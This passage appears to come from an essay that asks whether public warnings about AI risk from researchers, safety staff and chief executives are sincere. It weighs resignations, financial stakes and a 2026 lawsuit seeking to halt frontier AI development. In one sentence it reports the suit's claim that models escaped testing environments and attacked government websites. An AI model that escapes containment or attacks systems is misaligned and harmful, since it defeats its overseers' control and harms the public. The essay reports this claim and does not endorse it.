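Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called Amodei's proposals a step in the right direction, but wanted companies to pause as soon as possible while governments tried to negotiate an international slowdown. Sacks thought the proposals went too far. Amodei's position fits both a belief that careful companies should build AI and the financial interest of someone who owns part of an AI company.

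### What people gave up by leaving

Geoffrey Hinton was old enough to retire when he left Google in 2023, so he gave up little money that he needed, and he became the most quoted critic of a technology he had helped create. But the marketing theory explains very little about his warning, because he had no product to promote and made a point of saying that Google had acted responsibly. He also told the New York Times that he had once thought general AI was decades away and no longer did, so he was admitting a mistake as well as giving a warning.

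When Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, left in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although the exit papers said he could lose his vested shares. He said these made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After Vox published the terms that May, OpenAI dropped the threat and he kept the shares. The loss he expected when he refused is what matters for judging his sincerity. He later became well known for his AI forecasts, but he could hardly have counted on that.

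Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks. His resignation is good evidence that he objected to how OpenAI was run, but he gave up little by moving to a well-funded competitor that advertised its caution. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the same week and said publicly that he was confident the company would build safe AGI. He soon founded a company, and investors put a billion dollars into it that September. He gave no warning when he left and did very well financially, so his departure shouldn't be counted as a warning made at personal sacrifice.

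Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is a stronger case. He told Axios that he had been there for four months and that employees' shares began to vest after six, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Someone who cared mainly about money could have waited two months before posting the same message. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still had a financial interest in the industry because he owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. But in the same post he accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which was unlikely to raise its share price. He also said that he was leaving the industry, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

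Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Leike's post had 6.1 million views and that Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and wrote that "the world is in peril", had about a million. Coxon had more than 100 million with much the same message. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mostly to timing, because the public had turned against data centres in the months between. He adds that a warning can spread simply because people keep seeing it, whether or not it is true. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days after Coxon's warning.

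Coxon had little reason to expect fame, given that Sharma had drawn only a million views. The next person to resign will have seen what happened to Coxon and may reasonably hope for 100 million readers, a book or a political career. Future resignations will therefore be somewhat weaker evidence of sincerity, even if the people resigning give up just as much.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, stayed in his job and publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade above 10%. A high number makes his work seem important, so self-interest might explain the estimate. It is harder to see what he or Anthropic gained when he added that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". This admission reflected badly on his team while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

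### Warnings in court

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. They cite models that escaped from testing environments and attacked government websites, and they quote the companies' leaders, including Amodei and Musk, on AI's potential to destroy civilisation. They argue that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable.

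A company that tells the public its product may kill them will find it harder to claim later that it did not know of the danger. If the nonprofits win their suit, the executives' own words will have helped shut down their companies' main work. That is a large risk to take for an advertising slogan. But the chance of that outcome may be small, and the risk isn't evidence of why Musk spoke as he did in 2014 or Altman in 2015, since neither had reason then to expect such a suit.

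It does bear on what they have said since. Amodei published his second call for a slowdown 18 days after the nonprofits had quoted him in court. Either he meant it enough to accept the legal risk, or he thought that asking for regulation would make Anthropic look responsible to a judge. Lawyers may also encourage some kinds of warning, because a company that sells shares to the American public has to tell investors about its significant risks, and shareholders can sue if it hides them. Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares, so complete silence could also put them at legal risk.

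### Academics, staff and chief executives

The early academics who warned of AI risk weren't marketing, because they had nothing to market. Norbert Wiener was a professor lecturing on automation, and Stuart Russell annoyed his own field by raising the risks of AI. It is fair to ask whether particular academics enjoyed the attention, or whether the Singularity Institute's writers were pleasing their donors, but neither motive involves selling AI.

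Most of the safety staff at AI companies probably believe what they say. Reporters who spoke with dozens of people at Anthropic and OpenAI over several months found them "increasingly spooked", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). People who talk to reporters are not a random sample, but Coxon's lost shares and Hubinger's admission also suggest that the staff are sincere. The staff's agreement with one another counts for less, because many of them, like members of the wider safety community, were already worried when they joined.

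Chief executives' words deserve the least weight, since they can profit from sounding either frightened or reassuring. Legg, Altman and Musk each have some record of concern from before they had an AI company to promote, and Amodei at least has a record of research, so it is unlikely that they made up the whole danger for investors. Those records don't show whether the rules they now propose are good. Someone can believe that Amodei is afraid and still want others to write the law, because a frightened executive can still prefer rules that suit his company.
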